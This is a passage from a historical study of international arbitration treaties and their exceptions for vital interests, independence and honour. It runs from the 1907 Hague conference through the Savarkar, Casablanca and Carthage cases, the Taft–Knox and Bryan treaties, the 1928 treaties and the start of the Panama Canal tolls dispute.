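The 32 governments could still have signed a treaty among themselves. D'Estournelles describes a central table on which states could enter their commitments, replacing many separate treaties that all differed. Scott explains that the majority held back because a separate convention would have caused bitterness inside and outside the conference, and adds that its members remained free to make treaties in pairs. They were, but Germany had recommended that from the start. The supporters had praised the moral force of a common promise,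 and most of them could have made one without Germany, but they preferred to keep the conference friendly.

Higgins (1909), in *The Hague Peace Conferences*, noted that the attempt had failed for "even the simplest questions". Eyffinger (2007), in *A Highly Critical Moment*, a modern history of the conference, blames the lack of change in 1907 on the obstinacy of nations rather than the difficulty of the subject. This seems right for the general rule, since Germany had signed the same terms three years earlier. It is less convincing for the list, because the committee had honestly tried and failed to separate legal from political questions in commercial treaties.

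### Arbitration "without any restriction"

Mérey proposed a resolution that would have let the commission drop the matter. It stated that certain strictly defined subjects were suitable for obligatory arbitration without restriction, but that the delegates lacked the technical knowledge to choose them. It called on governments to study the question at home and tell one another, through the Netherlands, which subjects they would accept. Fry objected that the votes had shown many governments were ready to commit themselves at once, and the commission rejected the resolution by 30 votes to 14.

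Count Tornielli of Italy then suggested a plain statement of what the delegates had agreed on. Although a news report of the time, *Hague Peace Congress Makes Declaration*, credits an Italian count with the text, Hull says that Nelidov and Léon Bourgeois, the French president of the commission, drafted it. The declaration recognised the principle of obligatory arbitration and added that certain disputes, especially those about the interpretation and application of treaties, could be submitted to it "without any restriction whatever".

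The declaration did not name the disputes, and it described them as capable of submission to arbitration without obliging states to submit them. Its second point was close to the opening of Mérey's resolution, which the commission had just voted down. The declaration also left out the three exceptions, although the general rule containing them had won more votes than any other part of the draft. The delegations could all endorse arbitration without exceptions as long as they did not have to specify which disputes it would cover.

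Choate refused to support the declaration, calling it a surrender of the position that the majority had won. Fry regretted the loss of the treaty but saw the declaration as a record of what the commission had achieved. The commission adopted it, with the United States, Haiti, Japan and Turkey abstaining, and the full conference then passed it by 41 votes with three abstentions. The revised convention on peaceful settlement only called arbitration of legal disputes "desirable".

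The American and German governments kept using the exceptions after the debate. Root's treaties of 1908 contained all three, and in 1909 Germany and Britain extended the agreement whose wording Marschall had attacked.

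## The Savarkar case and other disputes between treaty partners

The delegates at The Hague in 1907 had almost no cases to go on when they argued about the exceptions. By August 1914, tribunals of the Permanent Court of Arbitration had given awards in eleven disputes that governments had agreed to arbitrate since October 1903. In eight of these, the two countries had a general arbitration treaty, and no government seems to have invoked vital interests, independence or honour. One of the eight, between Britain and France, concerned an Indian prisoner named Savarkar. Their treaty contained the standard exceptions, and French newspapers were calling the quarrel a matter of national honour.

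### The escape at Marseilles

British police arrested Vinayak Damodar Savarkar, an Indian revolutionary, at Victoria Station in London on 13 March 1910. According to Scroll.in, they charged him with sedition and with supplying the pistols used to kill a British official at Nashik. He fought in the English courts to avoid trial in India but lost, and on 1 July he sailed under guard on the mail steamer *Morea*.

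The Permanent Court of Arbitration's award, *Arrest and Return of Savarkar* (1911), sets out the facts. On 29 June the head of the London police told his counterpart in Paris that Savarkar would pass through Marseilles. The French interior ministry warned the local prefect that Indian revolutionaries might help him escape, and when the ship arrived a French police officer came aboard to arrange the watch with the British. Early on 8 July, Savarkar climbed through a porthole, swam to the quay and ran. A brigadier of the French maritime gendarmerie caught him after about five hundred metres and took him back to the ship, helped by two Indian policemen and a crew member who arrived after the arrest. The brigadier, who spoke no English, thought he had caught a sailor who had committed an offence on board. The *Morea* left with Savarkar the next day.

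If the brigadier had taken Savarkar to a French official instead, Britain would have had to request his extradition, and France might have refused because it regarded his offences as political. The socialist newspaper *L'Humanité* took up the case at once. Jean Longuet, a Paris barrister and a grandson of Karl Marx, wrote most of its articles on the case. He argued in *How Savarkar Had Been Delivered* (1910) and the pieces that followed that the French police had surrendered a political refugee by mistake and that Britain had to send him back. Non-socialist papers, such as the *Journal des débats*, soon agreed.

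Winston Churchill, then home secretary, told the Commons on 18 July that there had been no occasion to communicate with France (Hansard, 1910). Three days later Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, confirmed that the French government had approached Britain (Hansard, *Indian Prisoner Savarkar*). When the Labour member Keir Hardie asked whether Savarkar would stay on board ship until the governments reached a decision, Grey asked for notice of the question. Savarkar landed at Bombay the next day.

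The British departments disagreed about how to answer France. *When Savarkar jumped ship* (Pillai, 2018) quotes a note in which Churchill recommended submission to international law, even if it meant the "petty annoyance" of losing a criminal. Grey said he would like to be able to do what the French asked. The India Office replied that the trial was of the utmost political importance, because it believed Savarkar led a widespread conspiracy. One plan was to try him, suspend his sentence, hand him to France and then have him extradited to India to serve it. By September the government had decided against returning him. It told France that the gendarme had been at the port to prevent an escape, so the fact that he prevented one could not give Savarkar a right of asylum.

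### Whether either government relied on the 1903 agreement

Although the Anglo-French agreement of 1903 was still in force and the dispute was plainly legal, neither government mentioned the agreement in the documents that sent the case to The Hague. The special agreement of 25 October 1910 (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement Between the United Kingdom and France Referring to Arbitration the Case*, 1910) traces the decision to arbitrate to an exchange of notes on 4 and 5 October. Grey and Paul Cambon, the French ambassador, exchanged further notes on the day they signed it. Under these notes (United Nations, *The Savarkar Case*, 1911), the Hague Convention of 1907 would govern any point that the special agreement did not cover. The award mentions only the special agreement. Six years earlier, the same two countries had expressly submitted the Muscat case under Article I of the 1903 agreement.

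The treaty may still have played a part. The special agreement met the requirements of Article II by putting a single question to the arbitrators, whether international law required Britain to restore Savarkar to France, and by fixing the size of the tribunal and the dates for the written cases. But two governments would have signed much the same document whether they wanted to carry out a treaty without naming it or had no treaty at all.

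A statement Grey made the following March does not settle the point either. In Hansard's *Arbitration Treaties*, he tells the Commons that Britain had thirteen general treaties, each concluded for five years, and he counts the agreements to arbitrate the Savarkar case and the North Atlantic fisheries separately. But Britain and the United States had made the fisheries agreement under their general treaty of 1908, so the Savarkar agreement could also have been made under a general treaty.

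The clearest appeal to the treaty came from outside the government, in a letter from Francis de Pressensé, president of the French League of Human Rights, to the foreign minister, Stephen Pichon. *L'Humanité* printed it on 27 September. Pressensé wrote that France and Britain had agreed to arbitrate all disputes between them, and asked why France did not take this one to The Hague. He overstated the promise, which covered only legal disputes and had exceptions. But he was quoting a government's own promise back to it, as Sir Edward Fry had hoped people would when he defended the moral value of a weak treaty in 1907. Within eight days, the two governments agreed to arbitrate. The letter may have made no difference, because they had been negotiating since July and newspapers had been attacking Pichon for weeks.

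The campaigners also talked a great deal about honour. Bhikaji Cama, an Indian revolutionary who edited the paper *Bande Mataram*, wrote to *L'Humanité* that France should not yield to Britain in a case that concerned the country's honour. On 2 October the newspaper headed an article "A case of national honor". Although the treaties let states refuse arbitration on grounds of honour, these writers meant that honour required France to press its claim, and de Pressensé treated the insult to French territory as a reason to go to The Hague.

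The French campaign fits James Bryce's argument, made in 1904, that questions of honour were often the ones that most needed arbitration. By going to The Hague, Pichon could satisfy his critics at home without breaking with Britain. *L'Humanité*'s correspondent at the hearing worried that the judges would think France had brought the case only to save face.

Britain had a better excuse than France for refusing arbitration, because it could have called the suppression of an armed conspiracy in India a vital interest and nobody could have overruled it. The India Office was already close to saying so. The exchanges that Pillai and Scroll.in quote contain no such plea, perhaps because Britain gave up so little by agreeing to arbitration. According to a Foreign Office statement that *L'Humanité* printed on 7 October, Savarkar would stay in custody and his trial would continue, and Britain promised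 only to wait for the award before carrying out any sentence. The court in Bombay later sentenced him to fifty years.

### The award of February 1911

The five arbitrators met at The Hague on 14 February 1911. Auguste Beernaert of Belgium presided, and the others came from Britain, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Longuet offered a memorandum on Savarkar's behalf, but the tribunal refused it because only the two governments were parties to the case.

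*L'Humanité* reported that Eyre Crowe argued for Britain that France had given up any right of asylum in advance when its police agreed to guard the ship. André Weiss answered for France that a police chief could not speak for his country. The tribunal did not adopt Crowe's argument in that form, but it gave weight to the cooperation between the two police forces. It found that the British guards had good reason to count on French help, that nobody had used fraud or force, and that everyone had acted in good faith. Because the brigadier's superiors had not disowned his conduct before the *Morea* sailed, the British police could naturally assume that they approved of it. For these reasons, the tribunal held that Savarkar's arrest and return did not violate French sovereignty.

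The tribunal accepted that the arrest and handover had been irregular. But it found no rule of international law that required a country, in such circumstances, to return a prisoner because a foreign official had handed him over by mistake. It decided on 24 February that Britain could keep Savarkar.

Longuet considered it fraud that men on the ship had deceived the brigadier by shouting "Stop thief!". He objected on the facts and the law, and did not argue that judges should have stayed out of the matter. The arbitrators had in effect answered the question of honour by establishing what several policemen did in a few minutes on a quay and what their superiors had told them beforehand. The Spectator (1911) concluded that the court was useful for "minor international differences". It also reported that a Berlin newspaper, the *Post*, had attacked France for its subservience to Britain, so even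 a minor difference could let others question a country's dignity.

### The other cases at The Hague

The table lists the eleven cases in the order of their awards. It leaves out the Venezuelan and Japanese cases decided in 1904 and 1905, because the governments involved had agreed to arbitrate them before the Anglo-French agreement.

| Dispute | Parties | Award | General arbitration treaty | Did the parties cite it when they agreed to arbitrate? |
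|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat dhows | Britain and France | 1905 | 1903 | Yes |
| Casablanca deserters | France and Germany | 1909 | None | – |
| Grisbådarna sea boundary | Norway and Sweden | 1909 | 1905 | No |
| North Atlantic fisheries | Britain and the United States | 1910 | 1908 | Yes |
| Orinoco Steamship Company | United States and Venezuela | 1910 | None | – |
| Savarkar | Britain and France | 1911 | 1903 | No |
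| Canevaro claim | Italy and Peru | 1912 | 1905 | Yes |
| Interest on a war indemnity | Russia and Turkey | 1912 | None | – |
| *Carthage* | France and Italy | 1913 | 1903 | Yes |
| *Manouba* | France and Italy | 1913 | 1903 | Yes |
| Timor boundary | Netherlands and Portugal | 1914 | 1904 | No, they used a clause in their boundary convention |

Three more cases had begun by August 1914. France and Italy settled one, a dispute over other ships, before the tribunal decided it. Tribunals decided the other two only after the war. One concerned church property that Portugal had seized, and the other concerned French claims against Peru.

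In the fisheries case, the United States maintained that a treaty of 1818 limited Britain's power to regulate American fishermen in waters off Newfoundland and Canada. Britain put the question to the tribunal, although it could easily have refused on the ground that control of its own coastal waters concerned its independence. The tribunal decided in 1910 that Britain could make reasonable regulations without American consent.

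France went further in the cases of the *Carthage* and the *Manouba*. In January 1912, during the war between Italy and Turkey, Italian warships stopped these two French mail steamers in the Mediterranean and took them to Sardinia. The *Carthage* was carrying an aeroplane that the Italians believed was for Turkish use, and the *Manouba* had 29 Turkish passengers they suspected were soldiers. The French public was furious. Within days the two governments agreed to arbitrate under their convention of 1903, which had the same exceptions as the Anglo-French agreement.

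France then asked the tribunal for damages under three headings in each case: one franc for the offence to the French flag, 100,000 francs for moral and political injury, and a further sum for the losses of private persons. The first claim was almost entirely about honour, and France could have kept it away from judges. The tribunal found that Italy had acted unlawfully in seizing the *Carthage* and in the way it first seized the *Manouba*. It awarded 160,000 francs for private losses in one case and 4,000 in the other, but nothing for the flag or the moral injury, because it considered a public finding against Italy a serious penalty in itself.

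The Casablanca case shows that governments could do this without a treaty. In September 1908 the German consulate at Casablanca, a Moroccan port that French troops had occupied, tried to put six deserters from the French Foreign Legion, three of them German, on a ship. French soldiers took them from the consulate's staff by force. Germany demanded the release of the German deserters and an apology. France refused both, and by early November newspapers in both countries were writing about honour and the possibility of war. Germany's only general arbitration treaties were with Britain and Venezuela, so it had no duty to arbitrate with France.

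On 10 November the two governments agreed to send the whole dispute to The Hague. Each promised to express regret for its officials' conduct in accordance with the arbitrators' decision, so even the apology, the part that most clearly touched honour, depended on the award. In May 1909 the tribunal found that an official of the consulate had been gravely wrong to try to embark men who were not German, and that the French soldiers had been wrong not to respect the consulate's protection as far as they could. France did not have to hand over the deserters, and both governments expressed regret.

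The agreement came a year after Germany opposed a general treaty at the 1907 conference. It supports the German argument that governments willing to arbitrate did not need a general promise to do so. It also weakens the usual defence of the exception for honour, since two hostile great powers with no duty to arbitrate let a tribunal decide who should apologise.

France and Germany each supplied one of the five arbitrators, and the other three came from other countries. Two of them, Fry and the German delegate Johannes Kriege, had opposed each other in the 1907 debate.

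### Refusals that left no record

According to a count Denys Myers published in 1912, about one in eight pairs of countries had a general arbitration treaty, yet such pairs account for eight of the eleven cases. The treaties may not have caused the arbitrations, because countries with a treaty tended to have a good deal of contact and fairly friendly relations, which would give them more small disputes and make them more willing to arbitrate.

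The table also cannot show how often the exceptions prevented an arbitration, because it contains only disputes that both governments agreed to submit. An arbitration leaves a special agreement, printed arguments and an award, while a refusal may leave only one sentence in a dispatch. If a legal adviser predicts that the other side will call the matter vital, the minister may never propose arbitration, and there may be no record at all. The minister might then accept a poor settlement that looks like a diplomatic success from outside. Advice in foreign ministry files against proposing arbitration because of an exception would be better evidence of such cases than more awards.

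The clearest refusals on record are between countries that had no general arbitration treaty. After Panama broke away from Colombia in November 1903 with American support, Colombia asked the United States to submit Colombia's complaints to The Hague. John Hay, the secretary of state, refused in January 1904, saying the questions were political. Without a general treaty, he needed no exception to refuse. The following winter he signed a group of arbitration treaties that contained exceptions for vital interests, independence and national honour.

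Venezuela also refused to arbitrate several American claims, including the Orinoco company's, and the United States broke off relations in 1908. President Cipriano Castro lost power that December, and the new government agreed to arbitration within two months. If Castro had stayed in power, the Orinoco claim might have remained unsettled and the case might not have appeared in the table.

The best-documented dispute in which one treaty partner asked for arbitration and the other held back is the quarrel over Panama Canal tolls, which began in 1912. Other examples are scarce, perhaps because governments with a treaty were too embarrassed to refuse, as supporters of the treaties hoped, or because their partners expected a refusal and did not ask.

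### Whether a vital dispute had ever gone to arbitration

Hans Wehberg claims that no government had ever arbitrated a truly vital dispute. If he is right, that would explain why the exceptions never came up, since governments would have kept such disputes away from The Hague. In *Restrictive Clauses In International Arbitration Treaties*, he also criticises the German jurist Philipp Zorn for not distinguishing sharply enough between national honour and vital interests. The distinction affects the *Alabama* case, which defenders of the exceptions cited against views like Wehberg's.

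The *Alabama* is a very strong example of a dispute about honour. The United States blamed Britain for letting the ship leave a British port. In 1865 the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, rejected arbitration because British ministers were the "sole guardians of their own honour". Six years later another British government agreed to arbitrate, and in 1872 a tribunal at Geneva ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars. None of the Hague cases began with such a plain refusal to arbitrate on grounds of honour.

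The case is weaker evidence about vital interests. Before the arbitrators met, the two governments had agreed on the rules of neutrality that the tribunal should apply, and Britain had expressed regret for the ship's escape. The United States then also claimed the cost of prolonging the Civil War, which could have been enormous. Britain threatened to withdraw, and the arbitrators announced that they would not consider the claim. That left a large bill that Britain could afford. Wehberg could fairly say that the governments had removed the most dangerous parts of the dispute before the tribunal decided the rest.

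The Andean boundary between Argentina and Chile is a harder case for him. The disputed territory was large, and the two countries had prepared for war before they accepted a British award in 1902. Thomas Barclay counted territorial integrity among a country's vital interests, and by that definition Argentina and Chile had arbitrated a vital interest.

Wehberg could answer that neither country's survival depended on the boundary. But if only a threat to survival counts as vital, almost none of the disputes between treaty partners before 1914 came under the exception, and a government that invoked it over a boundary or a claim for damages would have broken its promise to arbitrate. If the term also covers territory, governments had already arbitrated vital disputes and had less need to exclude them. The treaties did not say which meaning applied, so a government could use the narrow one to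 defend the exceptions in public and the wide one to avoid a case.

### The states at war in August 1914

Few of the countries that went to war in the summer of 1914 had promised to arbitrate with their enemies. Germany had no general arbitration treaty with France, Russia, Belgium or Serbia. Austria-Hungary had none with Serbia or Russia. Britain and Austria-Hungary had signed one in 1905 and renewed it in 1910, but Britain still declared war on Austria-Hungary on 12 August. Treaties were more common between allies, such as Britain and France.

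In its reply of 25 July to the Austrian ultimatum, Serbia offered to refer the dispute to the tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers if Austria-Hungary was not satisfied with the reply. Austria-Hungary declared war three days later. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II, who had called the first Hague conference, suggested to the German emperor that the dispute should go to The Hague, without success. No treaty bound Austria-Hungary to arbitrate with Serbia, so it did not have to claim an exception.

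The 1904 arbitration treaty between Britain and Germany contained all three exceptions. They had last extended it to 12 July 1914, so unless they renewed it again, it lapsed 23 days before Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August. Even if the treaty had still been in force, it would have made little difference. The immediate issue between them was the German invasion of Belgium, whose neutrality both were bound to respect under a treaty of 1839. This was partly a legal question, but either government could have called it a vital interest, and it also concerned the interests of a third Power.

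## The Taft–Knox treaties of 1911

William Howard Taft publicly questioned the exception for honour a year into his presidency of the United States. In a speech in New York on 22 March 1910, he said he saw no more reason to keep matters of national honour from a court of arbitration than matters of property. He argued that law-abiding people had to take a quarrel over honour to court or leave it undecided, and that nations could do the same, although no sheriff could enforce a judgment against them. In another speech that December, he offered to make a treaty with some great nation covering every issue that negotiation could not settle, "whether honor, territory, or money". The editorial *President Taft on International Peace* (1911), which prints both speeches, reports that Britain and France eagerly accepted the offer.

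Secretary of State Philander Knox signed treaties with both countries on 3 August 1911, in the same terms. James Bryce, who had argued in 1904 that questions of honour were often the ones most in need of arbitration, signed for Britain. According to its preamble, the British treaty was meant to widen the 1908 treaty "so as to exclude certain exceptions" (text in the U.S. Senate's *Arbitration with Great Britain* (1911)). Knox replaced the three exceptions with a test of whether a dispute was justiciable and gave a commission the power to apply it.

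### A test in place of the exceptions

In *The United States and Peace* (1914), Taft gave two reasons for dropping the exceptions. First, the exceptions left each government free to insist that any question concerned its honour or vital interests. Second, a country was unlikely to go to war over anything else, so a treaty with these exceptions left out the disputes most likely to cause a war. Taft wrote in another book that such treaties settled only questions "that never would involve war in their settlement anyhow" (quoted in Noyes, *William Howard Taft and the Taft Arbitration Treaties*, 2011).

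Under Article I of the new treaty, the governments had to arbitrate a dispute that diplomacy had failed to settle if it met three conditions:

- it concerned an international matter;
- one country claimed a right against the other, under a treaty or otherwise;
- it was justiciable, meaning that a tribunal could decide it by applying "the principles of law or equity".

Knox took the word "justiciable" from an American Supreme Court opinion in a dispute between Kansas and Colorado over the water of a river they shared. Taft explained the test with the example of a coming exhibition in California. If Britain stayed away, no tribunal could order it to attend, however offended Californians might be. But if Britain had promised by treaty to take part, the United States would have a right that a tribunal could enforce.

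The 1908 treaties had also covered only legal disputes and questions about treaties, so the larger change in 1911 was the removal of the exceptions. A government could no longer admit that a dispute was a legal one and still refuse to arbitrate because the dispute was too important.

The word "equity" worried the majority of the Senate's Committee on Foreign Relations. The editorial *The Pending Treaty of Arbitration Between the United States and Great Britain* (1912) quotes the committee's report, in which the committee observed that equity had an exact meaning in English and American law but not in France. If it meant whatever was right and just to everyone concerned, almost any question could go before arbitrators. Taft replied that "law or equity" meant the binding rules of international law and did not include mere courtesy between nations. His reading fits the second condition, since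 a country had to claim a right before anyone considered equity. But the treaty did not define the word, and arbitrators might have read it more broadly than he did.

### Root's answers in the Senate

During the Senate debate in 1912, Elihu Root, who had negotiated the 1908 treaties and was now a senator, was asked whether the kinds of question that treaties usually excepted could ever be justiciable. In his reply, which Wilson prints, Root said that questions of a nation's independence could not be justiciable but most questions of honour could. He said that questions about the interests of other states could be too, but only if those states joined the proceedings.

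He was less definite about vital interests. He said the answer depended on how broadly one used the term, since people disagreed about what was vital. If an interest went "to the life of the Nation", he would not call the question justiciable.

On Root's reading, the new treaties would have covered nearly every dispute over honour and left out only threats to a country's existence, which were unlikely between the United States and Britain or France. But Root had brought back a test of importance that Article I did not contain. A tribunal may be able to decide a claim on legal grounds even if the decision would ruin the loser. In his later *Letter of Honorable Elihu Root to Honorable Will H. Hays*, about the League of Nations, Root described justiciable questions more simply as controversies about rights under international law and treaties. That definition is closer to Knox's wording, and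 it would make some very grave disputes justiciable.

### The commission and its voting rule

If the two governments disagreed about whether a dispute met the conditions of Article I, they had to put that question to a Joint High Commission of Inquiry. Each government would name three of its own nationals, unless the two governments agreed on a different membership. If at least five of the six found that the dispute qualified, it had to go to arbitration. In its other work the commission could only investigate, report and recommend.

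Suppose Britain claimed an island off Alaska under an old boundary treaty. Under the 1908 treaty, the American government could call the island a vital interest and refuse to arbitrate. Under the new one, Britain could take the refusal to the commission. If the three British members and at least two of the three Americans sided with Britain, the United States would have to arbitrate, even if the president still thought the island too important to risk. If only one American joined the British members, the vote would be four to two and the refusal would stand.

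The rule took the decision away from a government that wanted to refuse arbitration and gave it to commissioners, some of whom that government had chosen. The commissioners had to declare in writing that they would act impartially, but a president who appointed two men certain to support him could still block arbitration. Taft called the rule "a very mild provision" and thought it absurd to fear injustice from a vote that needed the support of two Americans.

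He had first suggested a stronger arrangement, in which either country could bring a complaint to the court at The Hague, which would decide whether the case was arbitrable and, if so, hear it. Knox believed that the Senate, and possibly the country, would not accept this. Sweden and Norway had already gone further than Knox in 1905 by letting arbitrators decide whether a dispute touched vital interests.

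The unratified British–American treaty of 1897 had also required five votes out of six in the most serious cases, but it applied that rule to the award itself. Knox required five votes only to decide whether a case should be heard. Once five commissioners agreed that it should, an ordinary tribunal could decide it by a simple majority.

A government could still prevent arbitration by refusing a special agreement. On the American side the agreement needed the Senate's consent, as in 1908, and Britain kept its right to consult a self-governing dominion first. The treaty also excluded Articles 53 and 54 of the 1907 Hague Convention, under which the Permanent Court could sometimes have a special agreement drawn up at the request of one party.

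Taft and Knox gave different accounts of how free the Senate would be to reject arbitration after the commission had voted for it. Taft wrote that good faith would require the president and the Senate to make the special agreement. They would have the power to refuse, but would be breaking the country's promise if they did. In a speech in Cincinnati in November 1911, Knox said that the Senate would deal with such an agreement "with unimpaired powers", just as if the commission had never been involved.

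If Knox meant that senators could properly reject the commission's finding, then the finding bound the president but not the Senate, whose consent he needed. Taft's account fits the text better, because Article III provided that the dispute "shall be referred to arbitration". Knox was also trying to reassure the senators who would vote on the treaty. On Taft's reading, the commission could not force a government to arbitrate, but a government that refused after the commission's finding would openly breach the treaty.

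### What the Senate removed

The committee's majority objected most strongly to the commission's power to decide whether a dispute was arbitrable. It argued that this was the most important question in any proposed arbitration and that the Senate could not constitutionally hand it to outsiders. It feared that other countries would use the clause to challenge American control of immigration, American territory, or the Monroe Doctrine, the policy of opposing European interference in the Americas.

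Root and two other senators answered the constitutional objection in a minority report, arguing that applying a rule was different from making one. When Congress taxed one kind of import and not another, a customs officer had to decide which kind had arrived, but nobody thought the officer was making law. Taft added that if the objection were sound, the United States could never have submitted a treaty question to arbitrators, yet it had often done so. Root did share one of the majority's concerns, that the commission might decide for itself where to draw the line between the two kinds of question. To address this, he proposed stating in the ratification that the treaty did not cover "purely governmental policy".

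In March 1912 the Senate voted 42 to 40 to delete the commission's power to decide. It also voted 46 to 36 to exclude from arbitration disputes over the admission of foreigners to the country or to state schools, territorial integrity, the debts of American states, and the Monroe Doctrine "or other purely governmental policy". It then approved the treaties as amended by 76 to 3. The Spectator (1912) thought the amended treaties had lost "all their peculiar purpose".

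After the amendment, either government could claim that a dispute was not justiciable, and the other had no way to get a ruling. The commission could still investigate and make recommendations, but it could not send the dispute to arbitration. In the example of the island, the United States could also rely on the exclusion for territorial integrity. Most of the new exclusions were clearer than the old ones because they named a subject, but "purely governmental policy" could cover almost anything a government had decided to do.

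Taft would have accepted the exclusion for the Monroe Doctrine and governmental policy if it had stood alone, because he thought such questions were not justiciable anyway. He objected more to the others, including the one for the admission of foreigners. Without a treaty, no country had to admit foreigners, so a tribunal would reject any claim that it had to. If a treaty did promise admission, the exclusion would protect only "a right to violate our own plighted faith". The same reasoning applies to vital interests and honour, because an exception to a duty to arbitrate legal claims matters most when the other side might win. A government could reply that it also needed protection from a wrong award, which had been Lord Salisbury's worry in 1896.

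The treaties never came into force because Taft refused to ratify them in this form, though he acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree with his decision. He said it was hardly conceivable that the United States would fail to arbitrate a dispute with Britain or France, and that he had wanted the treaties mainly as a model for other countries. Noyes explains that Taft hoped for a network of similar agreements, and that people often mentioned Germany and Japan as future partners. Because the treaties were mainly meant as an example, they lost most of their value once the Senate had removed their new feature. The 1908 treaties, with all three exceptions, remained in force.

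### The Institute's plan and the Bryan treaties

At its sessions of 1911 and 1912, according to Wilson, the Institute of International Law drew up an elaborate procedure for an international commission to follow when a state claimed that a dispute involved its national honour. The procedure was to supplement the Hague Convention. The claim itself brought in the commission, so the procedure did not depend on a definition of national honour.

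William Jennings Bryan, who became secretary of state in 1913, took up the part of Knox's plan that the Senate had found least threatening, a commission that could only investigate and report. Taft credited Bryan with one idea already in that plan, that either government could postpone an inquiry for a year. In 1913 and 1914 Bryan negotiated more than two dozen treaties based on inquiry and delay. Of these, 22 were ratified, none of them with Germany. Britain, France, Spain and China signed on 15 September 1914, six weeks after Britain entered the war.

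The British treaty, in the Foreign Office text from FCDO (1914), covered disputes "of every nature whatsoever" that diplomacy had failed to settle, except those whose settlement was "provided for and, in fact, achieved" under other agreements. Because of the words "in fact, achieved", a dispute that the United States refused to arbitrate under the 1908 treaty on grounds of honour still had to go to the commission. A government could therefore still use an exception to avoid arbitration, but not to avoid an inquiry.

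The treaties could cover such a wide range of disputes because the commission's report was not binding. In 1899, however, governments had excluded disputes involving honour or vital interests even from voluntary inquiries.

The United States was still making treaties of this kind in 1928. Its treaty with Germany, which appears in *Schieds- und Vermittlungsverträge der Vereinigten Staaten* (1929), a German collection of recent American treaties, set up a standing commission of five. Each government chose one member from its own country and one from a third country, and the two governments jointly chose a fifth from neither of their countries. Both countries promised not to go to war during the commission's investigation, which was normally limited to a year, but each could act as it liked after the report.

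If Britain claimed the Alaskan island under a Bryan treaty, the United States would have to let the commission investigate but could keep the island whatever the report recommended. Taft called Bryan's treaties a small but useful step. They also made a breach much easier to recognise, because anyone can see whether a government has gone to war before the commission reports, while whether a dispute affects a country's honour is a matter of opinion.

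### The "law or equity" treaties of 1928

On 6 February 1928, the United States and France signed a treaty to replace their 1908 agreement, which was about to expire. The treaty repeated the three conditions of Knox's test almost word for word and did not mention vital interests, independence or honour. A dispute had to go to the Bryan commission first. If the commission did not settle the dispute and it was justiciable, the governments had to arbitrate.

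The treaty excluded disputes that fell within either country's domestic jurisdiction, involved the interests of third parties, depended on the Monroe Doctrine, or depended on France's obligations to the League of Nations. It did not restore the commission's power to decide whether a dispute qualified. Each arbitration still needed a special agreement, which required the US Senate's consent.

"Domestic jurisdiction" was the broadest of the new exceptions. The German collection traces it to the Covenant of the League of Nations, which prevented the League's Council from recommending a settlement in such matters. The Covenant's exception applied only if the Council found that international law left the matter solely to the country claiming it. The American treaties left out both the reference to international law and the body that would make the finding. Taft had asked in 1919 for the Covenant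 to protect domestic policy, but he too had wanted this protection to depend on a finding that the dispute arose from such policy.

The phrase also changed meaning in translation. The English text of the 1928 treaty with Germany excluded matters within a country's own authority, while the German text, which had equal force, excluded matters within the jurisdiction of the country's courts. A tariff could fall under the English exception even if no court could review it. A foreigner's claim for damages might fall under the German exception because a local court could hear it, even if international law also protected the claimant.

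By April 1929 the United States had signed similar arbitration treaties with 17 countries, including Germany, and was negotiating with 14 more. Britain had not yet accepted the new draft, although its 1908 treaty had expired in June 1928. It said it first needed to consult the governments of the dominions.

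## The Panama Canal tolls dispute, 1912 to 1914

The 1908 treaty between Britain and the United States, with all three exceptions, was still in force when President Taft signed the Panama Canal Act on 24 August 1912. The act exempted ships in the American coastal trade from tolls on the canal, which was nearly finished. Britain objected that a treaty of 1901 entitled its ships to the same terms as American ones. This was a disagreement about what a treaty meant, the kind of dispute the two governments had promised to arbitrate. Britain asked for arbitration, but the United States never agreed to it.

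### What the 1901 treaty promised

In the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850, Britain and the United States agreed that neither would take exclusive control of a canal across Central America, and that any such canal would be open to the citizens of both on equal terms. The Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of November 1901 let the United States build and run a canal alone, but preserved the "general principle" of the earlier treaty. The 1901 treaty's first rule opened the canal to the ships of all nations that observed the rules "on terms of entire equality".

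In a memorandum issued when he signed the act, Taft argued that "all nations" meant every nation except the United States. He reasoned that because the United States was paying for the canal and held the land, it could let its own ships through free as long as it treated all foreign ships alike. One senator noted that other rules in the same article limited what warships could do in the canal, and argued that the United States could hardly have meant to accept those limits on its own territory in wartime.

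Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, answered both arguments in a long note, printed in the New Zealand General Assembly's *The Panama Canal (Papers Relative to)* (1913). The negotiators had copied the rules on warships from the Suez Canal convention of 1888, when the United States did not yet own the land. If Britain had been promised only the same treatment as other foreigners, Grey could not see what it had received for giving up its rights under the treaty of 1850.

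The history favoured Grey. Henry White, the American diplomat who had opened the talks in London, recalled that the American negotiators never thought their country wanted an exemption (Evening Post's *Canal Tolls* (1914)). Root (1913), in *The Obligations of the United States as to Panama Canal Tolls*, reminded the Senate that the United States had once made the same complaint against Canada. Canada charged 20 cents a ton on the Welland Canal but refunded 18 cents on cargo bound for Montreal or beyond. President Cleveland protested in 1888 that the refund denied American shippers the equal treatment on Canadian canals that they were due under an 1871 treaty, and Canada dropped it. Root admitted that he might be wrong about the Panama Canal, but both sides were arguing from texts and negotiating records, which a tribunal could read as well as they could.

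American law already reserved trade between American ports for American ships, so supporters of the exemption saw no foreign competitor to injure. In July 1912 the British chargé d'affaires, Alfred Mitchell Innes, wrote that Britain might have no objection if only genuine coastal trade benefited, but he doubted that any regulations could ensure this. Grey later explained that a shipper sending goods to an American port beyond the canal could unload them at another American port first and send them on in a coastal ship that paid no toll. A foreign ship making the whole voyage would lose the business.

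The amount at stake was small. Officials estimated that American coast-to-coast shipping would account for 1 million of the 10.5 million tons using the canal in 1915. At the toll Taft set for loaded merchant ships, $1.20 a ton, the exemption would have been worth about $1.2 million a year.

### Britain's offer of arbitration

Grey's note was dated 14 November 1912, and James Bryce, the British ambassador, handed it to Secretary of State Philander Knox on 9 December. Grey had no doubt that Britain was right, but he recognised that many distinguished Americans disagreed. He therefore declared Britain's "perfect readiness to submit the question to arbitration" if the United States preferred that to changing the act.

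Grey did not mention the 1908 treaty and offered arbitration as a choice, as one government could to another without any treaty. He kept the claim narrow by accepting that the United States could control the canal, defend it in war and subsidise its shipping by other means. In 1899 American delegates at The Hague had refused to let a mostly European court rule on a future canal. But Grey's wording left the United States much less to call a vital interest, because the dispute was now about one way of paying a subsidy.

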